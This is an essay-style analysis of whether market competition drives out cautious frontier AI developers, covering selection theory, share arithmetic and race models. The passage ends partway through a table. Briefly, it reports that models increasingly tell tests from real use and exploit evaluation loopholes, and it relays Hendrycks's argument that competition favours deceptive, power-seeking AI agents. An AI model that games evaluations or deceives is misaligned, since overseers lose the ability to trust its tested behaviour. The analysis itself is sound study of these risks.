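# Market Selection Against Cautious AI Developers

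## The claim that markets remove cautious AI developers

Market selection is the process by which firms that earn more grow and firms that earn less shrink or disappear, regardless of what they intended. The economist Armen Alchian set out the classic version of the idea in 1950, and in recent years several writers have applied it to the companies that build the most capable AI models. They focus on precaution, which is anything a developer does to reduce harm that uses money, computing power or time, or that means giving up product features. A cautious developer takes more precaution than its rivals at the same level of capability, so it gives up resources or features that they keep. If customers and investors care mainly about what they get for their money, the cautious developer should lose ground, however good its founders' intentions.

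Most well-known frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, made some promise about safety when they started.

### Companies that set out to be careful

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had already publicly expressed concern about machines more intelligent than people. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders reportedly got Google to promise an ethics board. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI groups to form Google DeepMind.

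Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called research into the harms of advanced AI "an animating cause" of the launch.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, split off from OpenAI. Dario Amodei left in December 2020 and 14 other researchers eventually followed, according to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors. The group believed that models keep improving as developers use more computing power, but that a model will not learn what its values should be from computing power alone. They set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors have a duty to increase profits but may put a stated mission first.

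Such founders are still starting companies, and any account of markets removing cautious developers has to include these new entrants. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, left to found Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by the time of *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), although outsiders knew little else about it.

### The argument and its advocates

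Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers differ in how much precaution they take.
2. Precaution costs money, time or sales.
3. Customers and investors move toward whichever developer offers more for less.
4. So cautious developers lose ground to less cautious ones.
5. Founders' intentions do not change the outcome, because it depends on what a company does and what that conduct earns.

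The fourth line does not follow from the lines before it. Precaution might bring in revenue from customers who prefer a safer product, in which case the cautious developer need not lose anything. A developer can also lose ground without disappearing. If it has slack (profit, cash or owner control that lets it act against its short-term commercial interest and survive), it can stay cautious for a long time at a smaller size.

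The bluntest version of the claim comes from the podcast *All-In*. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that collects forecasts made on the show, quotes an unnamed speaker as saying in June 2024 that "the companies that care about safety more than others are going to lose". The speaker called the situation tragic and the mechanism a "Darwinian effect". One of the show's hosts, the investor David Sacks, had become the White House's AI and crypto czar by the time the venture capital firm a16z interviewed him (*David Sacks*, 2025).

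Dan Hendrycks arrived at a similar view from evolutionary theory. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and became safety adviser to Musk's company xAI, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that where stealing trade secrets or deceiving regulators is lucrative and hard to detect, a business that does so "will most likely outperform its more principled competitors". The claim depends heavily on those two conditions. Hendrycks is also less concerned with companies than with the prospect that competition will favour selfish AI systems.

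Critics quickly challenged the reasoning. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, responded to Hendrycks's longer paper and asked for an actual model, of the kind common in both biology and economics. *The Selfish Machine* grants that the market weeds out unsuccessful AIs and keeps the best, but denies that selfish and deceptive machines follow. The premise that both sides accept is not enough to show that markets remove cautious developers. An unsuccessful AI is one that does its job badly, and nobody has shown that cautious developers make more of those.

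The *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, has the most guarded wording: "Firms that invest heavily in risk mitigation may face competitive disadvantages" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Its example is a developer that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. This claim is much weaker than the one on the podcast, and much easier to defend, because a firm can face a disadvantage and still do well.

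### A first look at the premises

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues found that these frameworks varied substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability. Meta's framework ruled out releasing a model that the company rated high-risk, while xAI's framework tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. It is harder to establish whether the companies' conduct differs as much as their documents do, because there are no standard external audits and little public information on compliance. This makes the argument hard to test, since finding out whether cautious developers lose requires knowing which developers are cautious. A company's founding story is poor evidence of its caution.

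The drawbacks of precaution are easier to show. Filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs take extra computing power, and systems that watch for malicious users can interfere with legitimate safety research.

Precaution can also lose a company sales. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order for federal agencies to drop Anthropic's products, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that other customers might also delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protections. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable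 risk in a prospectus, so the warning does not measure lost sales. The case is also an unusual example of market selection, because a government punishing a supplier is different from a customer choosing a better deal. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company, though a divided appeals panel upheld the designation the next month.

A more ordinary customer spoke on a June 2026 episode of *All-In*, according to a transcript on Cockatoo, a transcription site. The speaker's company used AI models for scientific work until developers began to restrict that use, citing a risk of bioweapons. The speaker expected to switch to open-source models, which the company could run on its own machines. This is one customer's forecast of its own behaviour, but it matches what the argument predicts. The switch would also reduce the developer's revenue without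 making anyone much safer, since the work would continue outside the developer's safeguards.

Business buyers in general seem to want more for less, but part of the "more" may be a kind of safety. In a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, reported in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, the leading measures of success with AI were productivity improvements (55%) and cost reduction (51%). Futurum also says that buyers are shifting their attention to reliability and security. Investors are even less predictable. They put $3 billion into Safe Superintelligence when it had little to show the public except its founder's record and its name.

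Events so far fit the conclusion poorly. Two years after the podcast remark, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner SpaceX in the AI race, and gave most of the credit to its early focus on business customers. Axios added that the lead could be fleeting. By the autumn the company's growth had slowed to 45% over three months, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) attributed largely to a temporary decline in the practical quality of its models relative to rivals'. Neither explanation involves precaution. Other factors seem to move market share in this industry by enough that they could easily hide any share lost to precaution.

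Anthropic's success does not by itself refute the argument. The company might have grown faster if it had taken fewer precautions. It might also have become less cautious, in which case its success would be weak evidence about how cautious companies do.

### Replacement, change and incentive

The claim that competition destroys caution is ambiguous. It could mean that less cautious firms replace cautious ones, which is selection. It could also mean that cautious firms survive but become less cautious under pressure, which is adaptation. Or it could mean that every firm, even one with careful founders, has good reason to cut corners from the start.

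A little arithmetic separates selection from adaptation. Let *s* be a developer's market share and *p* its precaution, measured, say, as the percentage of its computing power that goes to safety work. The industry's average precaution, weighted by market share, is P = Σ *s·p*. Writing *s′*, *p′* and P′ for the values a year later, the change splits exactly into two sums:

P′ − P = Σ (*s′* − *s*)·*p* + Σ *s′*·(*p′* − *p*)

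The sum containing (*s′* − *s*) captures selection because only market shares change in it. The sum containing (*p′* − *p*) captures adaptation. Suppose two developers each hold half the market and spend 20% and 10% on safety, for an average of 15%. If the more careful developer shrinks to 30% of the market, the average falls to 13%. The average also falls to 13% if that developer keeps its half of the market but cuts its safety spending to 16%. Someone tracking only the average could not tell these cases apart, and tracking only market shares would miss the second.

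The incentive claim can be true without any change over time. Both developers might spend 10% on precaution from the first day, because each expects that spending one percentage point more would give the other the lead. Both then spend less on precaution than they would like, even though neither displaces the other or changes its spending.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, explains when this incentive is strong. Dafoe defines competitive pressure as how much a developer's chance of winning rises with each extra unit it invests in winning, while its rival's investment stays fixed. There is little or no pressure if luck decides the contest, or if one side is so far ahead that effort changes nothing. Pressure can be high when the two are level. In Dafoe's account, rising pressure makes some competitors drop out and leads those who stay to put more into winning and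 less into everything else.

The evidence from inside Anthropic concerns adaptation and incentive much more than replacement. In February 2026 the company removed from its safety policy a commitment that could have stopped a release. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). According to the newsletter The State of AI, a departing employee told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to take over the work of improving AI. The same filing shows about $131 billion on hand, so the company is in no danger of failing early and isn't hurrying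 for lack of cash. More slack would protect a cautious developer from replacement, but it would do much less about a belief that the leader takes everything.

### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

"Safety" is also ambiguous. Customer-facing safety protects the buyer from problems such as errors, leaks and embarrassing outputs. External safety mainly protects people who are neither buyer nor seller, for example by preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control of an AI system. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions suffers directly if the model leaks account details, and will pay to avoid that. If a stranger uses the same model to help make a pathogen, the bank suffers no more than anyone else.

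Bengio and colleagues describe the consequence as a typical market failure. When harms fall on third parties, or are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, companies have less reason to spend money preventing them. One of their examples is a system that enables people to create non-consensual intimate images, whose price does not reflect the harm to victims. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the harm from a catastrophic incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Losses of that size would fall mostly on third parties.

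Dafoe drew this distinction in reply to a critic who argued that competition often improves safety, since people pay extra for safer cars and baby products. The critic agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but attributed this entirely to harm to third parties. If advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers, the critic said, safety would not be a big problem. Dafoe replied that they were using the word "safety" differently. Competition itself supplies the safety that helps a developer win, and he meant only the safety that does not improve performance. Dafoe also disagreed that harm to third parties was the only cause, because a developer in a close contest may rationally accept a greater risk to itself to keep up.

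The remainder in Dafoe's sense is therefore close to external safety, but the two differ in scope. The remainder also includes risks that developers take with their own survival, and it excludes some work that protects outsiders if that work also improves the product. For instance, training a model on human feedback teaches it both to be helpful and to avoid harm, so developers have a commercial reason to do it even if they don't care about outsiders.

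Dafoe's definition makes the argument more precise, but also close to true by definition. If safety means whatever does not help a developer win, competition will discourage it. The open question is then how many of the precautions that matter do not help a developer win. The answer can change even if the technology does not. For example, a court that made developers pay for harm to outsiders would give them a commercial reason to prevent it. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is uncertain whether existing liability law can do that for AI, partly because it is difficult to trace a given harm to a particular design choice.

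## How markets select among firms, and when they do not

Alchian's 1950 article came out of a dispute about how managers think. Economics textbooks assumed that firms maximize profit, but researchers who questioned managers found them setting prices by a rule of thumb based on full cost. The economist Richard Lester argued that the theory was therefore wrong, and another economist, Fritz Machlup, replied that managers did make the textbook calculations. Levallois, in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008), quotes Alchian calling both positions irrelevant. Alchian thought a theory could be right about an industry even if it was wrong about how everyone in it made decisions.

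### Alchian's argument

Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by arguing that a firm cannot aim at maximum profit when it cannot foresee the future. Each action has a range of possible profits, and one action may have a higher average but a wider spread than another, so neither can be called the maximum. A developer deciding whether to test a model for another two months faces a similar choice. The delay will probably reduce sales, but it might prevent a disaster that would cost far more.

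Alchian argued that profit determines which firms survive, whatever their motives: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear". He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one road. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict which travellers will keep moving, although none of them planned a route.

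On this view, good intentions neither help nor hurt an AI developer in the market. A company that tests heavily because its founders fear catastrophe will do as well as one that tests heavily because its lawyers fear lawsuits, if the testing costs and earns both companies the same.

A firm only has to beat its actual competitors. Alchian wrote that the award in a race goes to the fastest "even if all the competitors loaf". If every frontier developer spent a fifth of its computing power on safety, none would lose ground to the others. Selection acts on differences in precaution between rivals, and it can do so whether the general level of precaution is high or low.

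Alchian gave luck a large role in firms' success. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level with the winner. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's long success is therefore weak evidence that its conduct was sound, unless one knows how many companies started and what risks they took.

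The prediction is about which firms survive, so it can come true without any firm changing. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the industry's average use of labour falls anyway. Similarly, average precaution in the AI industry could fall even if every founder truthfully reported that competition had not changed their company's precautions.

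Market selection can only favour conduct that some firm already practises. Alchian wrote that "what really counts is the various actions actually tried", and he warned economists against assuming that firms would converge on the best possible action. If no frontier developer lets outside auditors block a release, market outcomes cannot show whether a developer that did so would prosper.

This also limits the pessimistic argument. If two developers devote 20% and 10% of their computing power to safety, selection between them can pull the industry's average down towards 10%. The average can fall below 10% only if one of them cuts its share below that level or a new company enters with a lower share.

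Alchian expected firms to change by copying whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Because they copy imperfectly, they sometimes innovate by accident, and they may also copy the wrong thing. A rival that wants to repeat Anthropic's success has to guess whether it came from the company's caution, its early focus on business customers or something else.

### Whether survivors must maximize profit

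Under Alchian's version, a cautious developer can survive if it makes a profit and is no worse than its rivals overall. The claim that such developers must disappear needs a stronger argument. Blume and Easley's survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) quotes Stephen Enke's 1951 argument that competition will in the long run leave only firms that have "almost or completely" optimized their position. Enke limited this to firms in active competition with one another, not isolated monopolies.

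Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may assume firms maximize profit because natural selection removes those that don't. He allowed an exception for firms with outside support, writing that a business that fails to maximize its returns "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from outside". This exception is minor in most industries, but it may be the most important part of his argument for AI companies, which have raised enormous sums from investors.

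Sidney Winter wrote a doctoral thesis on whether Friedman's conclusion followed. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls building simple models of an evolving industry and finding that the conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

Markets can select for profitable conduct only if that conduct persists. Friedman allowed a firm's conduct to come from habit, "random chance, or whatnot". But if a firm hits on a profitable action by chance this year and picks another at random next year, its growth does not make the profitable action more common. Similarly, if an AI developer grows while it is cautious and then relaxes its rules, its growth adds to the market share of less cautious developers.

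Winter and Richard Nelson later developed a model in which Friedman's conclusion does hold. Prices are fixed, all firms can use the same technology, and each firm grows by reinvesting its earnings. Under these assumptions, one way of doing business is always the most profitable, and firms that follow it come to dominate. Nelson and Winter saw that outside such a model, the ranking of firms by profit could change with market conditions. This is plausibly true of precaution, which might earn very little in a quiet year and a great deal in the year after a serious accident. Whether a cautious developer survives could then depend on which kind of year came first.

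Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that when profits are random, the firms that maximize expected profit are not the most likely to survive. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps a limited cash reserve and pays out the rest, so a run of losses eventually exhausts the reserve. Firms that keep more cash than their shareholders would like last longer.

The fullest test of Friedman's claim is in Blume and Easley (2002), *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, which presents two models. The first has no outside investors. Each owner has one firm and decides each year how much of its revenue to spend and how much to reinvest. Selection in this model works much as Friedman claimed. If two owners are equally patient, the firm that consistently earns a higher return drives out the other.

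The condition about patience matters because survival in the model depends on the product β·R, where R is the return on the last unit invested and β is the weight the owner gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. Suppose a cautious firm doubles each unit invested and its rival multiplies it by 2.2. If the cautious firm's owner has a β of 0.99 and the rival's owner has a β of 0.90, both products equal 1.98 and neither firm drives out the other. The more patient owner makes up for the lower return by reinvesting a larger share of the proceeds.

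Even in this model, the economy may never settle down. As firms grow, their output changes prices, and the new prices change which firms are most profitable. Blume and Easley constructed examples with endless cycles, and added in a later survey that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Friedman's claim holds up less well in the second model, which adds investors. If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund a firm that fails to maximize profit, so selection has no such firms to remove. If investors disagree, some will fund such firms, and the firms last as long as those investors have money. Blume and Easley found cases in which investors with mistaken forecasts grow wealthier. Those investors misjudge profits, whereas some backers of a cautious developer may knowingly accept a lower return, but both kinds of investor can keep a firm operating while their money lasts.

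### The share equation

The critics on Marginal Revolution who asked Hendrycks for an actual model could have started with a simple one. Let *s*ᵢ be developer *i*'s share of the market and *g*ᵢ the growth rate of its revenue. Then

d*s*ᵢ/d*t* = *s*ᵢ·(*g*ᵢ − ḡ)

where ḡ = Σ *s*ᵢ·*g*ᵢ is the average growth rate, weighted by market share. Biologists call this the replicator equation. It follows from the definition of a share, which is one developer's revenue divided by everyone's: a ratio grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom. A developer gains share if it grows faster than average and loses share if it grows more slowly, however fast that is.

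Take two developers of equal size. The cautious one multiplies its revenue by 2.0 every year and its rival by 2.2. After *t* years the cautious developer's share is

*s* = 2.0ᵗ / (2.0ᵗ + 2.2ᵗ)

which comes to 38% after five years and 28% after ten. If the growth rates never changed, the share would fall below 5% after about 31 years. The cautious developer is not shrinking at any point. Its revenue is 32 times larger after five years and about a thousand times larger after ten. Its staff would see a company succeeding beyond anyone's hopes, and it would still be losing its influence over the industry.

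The same equation shows what happens to precaution. If each developer keeps its own level of precaution *p*ᵢ, the industry average P changes at the rate

dP/d*t* = Σ *s*ᵢ·*p*ᵢ·(*g*ᵢ − ḡ)

The sum is the covariance between precaution and growth, weighted by market share. If more cautious developers tend to grow more slowly, the covariance is negative and average precaution falls. When the cautious developer uses 20% of its computing power for safety and its rival uses 10%, the average falls from 15% to 12.8% in ten years. If precaution and growth are unrelated, selection does not change average precaution, even if it drives some developers out of business for other reasons.

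A safety premium can reverse this outcome. Suppose that customers who believe the cautious developer is safer raise its growth factor by 15%, so that its revenue multiplies by 2.3 a year while its rival's still multiplies by 2.2. Its share then rises to 56% after five years and 61% after ten. With a premium of 10%, the two developers would grow at the same rate. The equation does not establish whether or why buyers would favor the developer they believe is safer.

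The premium has to raise the developer's growth every year to reverse the decline. Suppose a reputation for safety raises its revenue by 10% once and for all, while its growth stays at 2.0. This makes up for exactly one year of slower growth, after which the developer's share falls below half and keeps falling. The premium could raise growth every year if the developer earned a higher price each year and spent the extra income on computing power, which is how growth works in Nelson and Winter's model.

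The example's weakness is that it assumes constant growth rates, whereas real ones vary. The equation holds for any growth rates but does not explain what determines them.

### How strongly real markets select

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, whereas fast and strict selection would have removed the inefficient ones. Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. These gaps also last, since a plant keeps roughly 60% to 80% of its advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next.

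A concrete plant's ability to stay in business with such a handicap suggests that a developer could bear a fairly large cost of precaution. But the developer is in a weaker position than the plant, because it has to keep paying for larger training runs to remain at the frontier, whereas a concrete plant can survive without matching its best rival's investment every year.

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied which plants survive among makers of 11 fairly uniform products, including ready-mixed concrete, white bread and sugar. Most earlier studies had measured a plant's productivity by its revenue, which mixes up efficiency with the ability to charge a high price. For these products, the economists could observe quantities and prices separately. More efficient plants tended to charge lower prices. Both efficiency and strong demand helped a plant survive, but differences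 in demand mattered more.

Selection therefore acts on profitability, and a firm with higher costs can survive if enough customers want to buy from it. A cautious developer would need that kind of demand. The study is not evidence that customers will pay for caution, since a concrete plant may have strong demand simply because it is the nearest.

Selection can also be slow, or favour the wrong firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, describes work by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison (1994), whose models of competing organizations took a very long time to settle. In many cases, weaker strategies that became established early were never displaced. In a model by Jerker Denrell and colleagues, if luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, the best performers are increasingly the luckiest firms, and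 selection can work against the most skilled.

Outside money can have a similar effect. Kiyohiko Nishimura and colleagues (2005) followed Japanese firms from 1994 to 1998 and found that efficient firms left the market during the banking crisis while inefficient ones survived.

In biology, a harmful trait can spread because it occurs together with a useful one, and the special issue's editors apply this idea to organizations. If the most cautious AI developer happens to make the best coding model, caution will gain market share whether or not anyone wants it. Caution will lose share if the least cautious developer has the best model, for reasons unrelated to what caution costs.

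### Conditions at the AI frontier

Market selection among frontier developers is unreliable because there are only a handful of them, and one good or bad model can outweigh every other difference between them. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% over three months, which counted as a slowdown, yet that rate would multiply revenue by 4.4 if it continued for a year. The cautious developer in the example falls about 2.4% further behind its rival every three months. Nobody could detect that gap among swings as large as Anthropic's, but it would halve the developer's size relative to its rival in just over seven years.

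When there are few companies, the market also has fewer kinds of conduct to select among. In a town with 200 restaurants, someone has probably tried every sensible combination of price and quality. The frontier developers have tried only a few combinations of caution and capability, and several of them grew out of one another and share habits and former colleagues.

Outside funding further weakens Alchian's test of survival. OpenAI grew for years while losing money, so its fate depended on investors' forecasts rather than realized profit. Friedman's exception has become the normal case, and Blume and Easley's second model is a better guide than their first. Whether a cautious developer survives then depends on who its investors are and what they believe about precaution. For years before market results show who was right, investors can fund a developer because they think precaution protects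 it from ruin, or withhold funding because they think precaution wastes computing power. How much freedom this gives today's companies depends on what they have left after paying for the next model.

Fast growth makes it easier for a developer to survive but harder to stay at the frontier. In a stagnant industry, a developer that lost share would have to dismiss people and close offices. In a market that doubles every year, it can lose share and still hire. But the cost of staying at the frontier may rise with the leader's revenue. Suppose a competitive training run always costs 40% of the faster-growing developer's annual revenue. After ten years, the cautious developer in the example has 39% of its rival's revenue, so it could not pay for the run even if it spent everything it earned. It would no longer be a frontier developer, even though its revenue was still doubling every year.

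Several AI companies have lost their place at or near the frontier without going bankrupt. Inflection AI, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman helped to start, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and what remained of Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses. That August, Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Character.AI kept its chatbot service but moved away from training its own large models.

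Caution does not seem to have caused either case. Both companies faced rivals with far more money and computing power. Still, a cautious developer that lost to its competitors would probably end up in a similar position. Companies drop out of the frontier contest quite often but go on trading under the same name, so counting only bankruptcies would greatly understate how much selection occurs. A developer that has dropped out in this way has much less direct influence on the safety of the most capable models, even if it is financially healthy.

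### How Darwinian the process is

Hendrycks reaches a pessimistic conclusion by a different route, starting from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, their traits must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions because there are many of them, some spread more widely than others, and developers model new ones on old ones. In his view, natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism arises only in special circumstances. He expects companies under competitive pressure to hand more and more decisions to the most effective AI agents, which will tend to deceive and seek power.

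The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, traits pass from parent to offspring with small random changes, and no one chooses which offspring survive. In AI development, by contrast, companies borrow ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier models, they make large changes on purpose, and people decide which systems to build and release.

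Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a closer comparison. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and these dogs satisfy Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do. The result of selection depends on what the breeder wants. They don't take this as a guarantee of safety, since people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without human supervision, selfish ones would probably emerge and be very dangerous.

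Boudry and Friederich's reply is convincing against the step from "selection" to "selfishness". It is less reassuring about companies, because no single breeder controls selection in a market. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can produce results that no participant intended, but they point to the record of other dangerous technologies, including nuclear power. Some early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards, but reactors became safer over the decades.

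But nuclear power is a weak example of what competition does by itself. Boudry and Friederich attribute such progress to consumer preferences, strict regulation and liability law, and the regulation of reactors was severe. They cite analysts who think it became excessive and held the industry back. The case shows that an industry can become safer while its firms compete, provided that someone outside the market sets the rules. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and even its makers don't fully understand how it works.

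This dispute does not undermine Alchian's argument, which never depended on biology. When the economist Edith Penrose criticized his use of evolution, he replied that the theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He had added the analogy because readers of a draft found it helpful. Levallois reads the theory as fundamentally a statistical argument about populations of firms. It requires only that firms differ, that their conduct lasts for a while, and that their growth depends on that conduct.

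The comparison with breeding is still useful for understanding AI companies because it focuses on who does the selecting. Business customers select for customer-facing safety, but no comparable group of buyers selects for external safety. A developer that provides external safety therefore bears the cost without gaining growth, unless courts, regulators or investors do the selecting instead.

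## What a developer loses by slowing down alone

In the share equation, precaution slows a developer's growth, but the equation doesn't include the reasons. At the AI frontier, much of the effect comes from delay. While a developer tests a model, its rivals are already selling theirs. Its safety researchers also use chips that could be training the next model. If the developer then reaches an important capability later than its rivals, it may also lose the customers and investors that go to the first developer to reach it.

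The time needed for testing is probably growing. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now more often tell a test from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer that wants to be as confident in this year's model as it was in last year's may therefore have to test longer.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this trade-off that later writers on AI races still cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Extra precaution therefore lowers a team's chance of winning, and it reduces the risk of disaster only if that team still wins.

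How far the teams cut safety depends on the number of teams (*n*), their maximum capability (µ), and their enmity (*e*). Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so a high µ means that skill matters more than skimping on safety. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s*·*e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain ε·*s*·*e*/µ equals the loss ε/*n*, which gives

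*s* = µ/(*e*·*n*)

or full safety if the formula exceeds 1. With two teams and both µ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses 0.5, so a disaster is as likely as not. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2.

The formula describes teams that all behave alike, but the same set-up can show what happens when one team is more careful. If one of the two teams chooses a safety level of 0.8 while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only if its capability is at least 0.3 higher. This cuts its chance of winning from one half to about one quarter. The probability of disaster falls from 50% to 43%, whereas it would fall to 20% if both teams chose 0.8.

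A careful team does better if it is ahead and everyone knows it. When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Its safety therefore ranges from almost none when it is barely ahead to complete when it is far ahead. Making capabilities public raises the average risk, because close contests are common. In the two-team example, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

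Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simplified. It has one race with one winner, each team chooses its safety level once, and no team can respond to what a rival does. It also leaves out time and computing power, which are what a real developer gives up by slowing down.

### Computing power, danger and the prize

The economist Gan (2026) includes both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each developer in his model divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The developers race through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

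Halving the share spent on research from 50% to 25% lengthens a developer's takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22. This is partly because total computing power doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more chips when it reaches each later stage. Research also has diminishing returns.

The danger at any moment is

λ = [*h*(F) + *k*(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

where F is capability, Ḟ is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term *h*(F) is the danger of having a system that capable in use, which accumulates every month. The term *k*(F)·Ḟ is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been.

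Delay exposes the developer to danger for more months, but it also means the developer knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. Gan chooses numbers for which the added knowledge lowers the risk more than the added exposure raises it. Adding up the hazard rate λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

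Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. If developer *i* arrives after T*ᵢ* months, it wins with probability

*pᵢ* = e^(−κT*ᵢ*) / Σ e^(−κT*ⱼ*)

where the sum runs over all the developers and κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan's value for κ is 0.075, so each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. Three developers that arrive together each have a 33% chance. If one of them arrives two months late because it tested for longer, its chance falls to 30%. A developer that arrives a year late has a 17% chance. Short delays are cheap in this model, and long ones cost most of the prize.

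A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them, so even a selfish developer has some reason to slow down. Let V be the reduction in the industry's cumulative hazard per month of delay. If a single rule makes all the developers slow down together, nobody loses ground, and the month costs them only the interest on delayed profits. They should accept it whenever V is at least *r*, the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. A developer deciding for itself accepts the delay only if

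V ≥ N·*r* + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of developers and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate appears N times because a developer that slows down alone removes only the danger from its own research, which is one Nth of the total. The other term is the lost chance of the prize. With three developers and a prize worth half the industry's value, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. It is 33 times as high as the threshold for slowing down together.

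### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

With these numbers, three racing developers put half their computing power into capability research and finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common floor is a minimum level of precaution that binds every competitor. Under the floor that maximizes their joint profits, the developers would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

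Under this rule, developers would put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, which is close to stopping. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. Neither rule is necessarily best for society, because Gan counts only the developers' profits and leaves out what customers would gain from faster progress and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

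Gan then asks how much of the extra danger comes from the contest for the prize and how much from each developer counting only its own share of the hazard. The answer depends on which he removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the danger its research creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take more risk for any given prize.

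Gan repeats the exercise for a world in which racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

| | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
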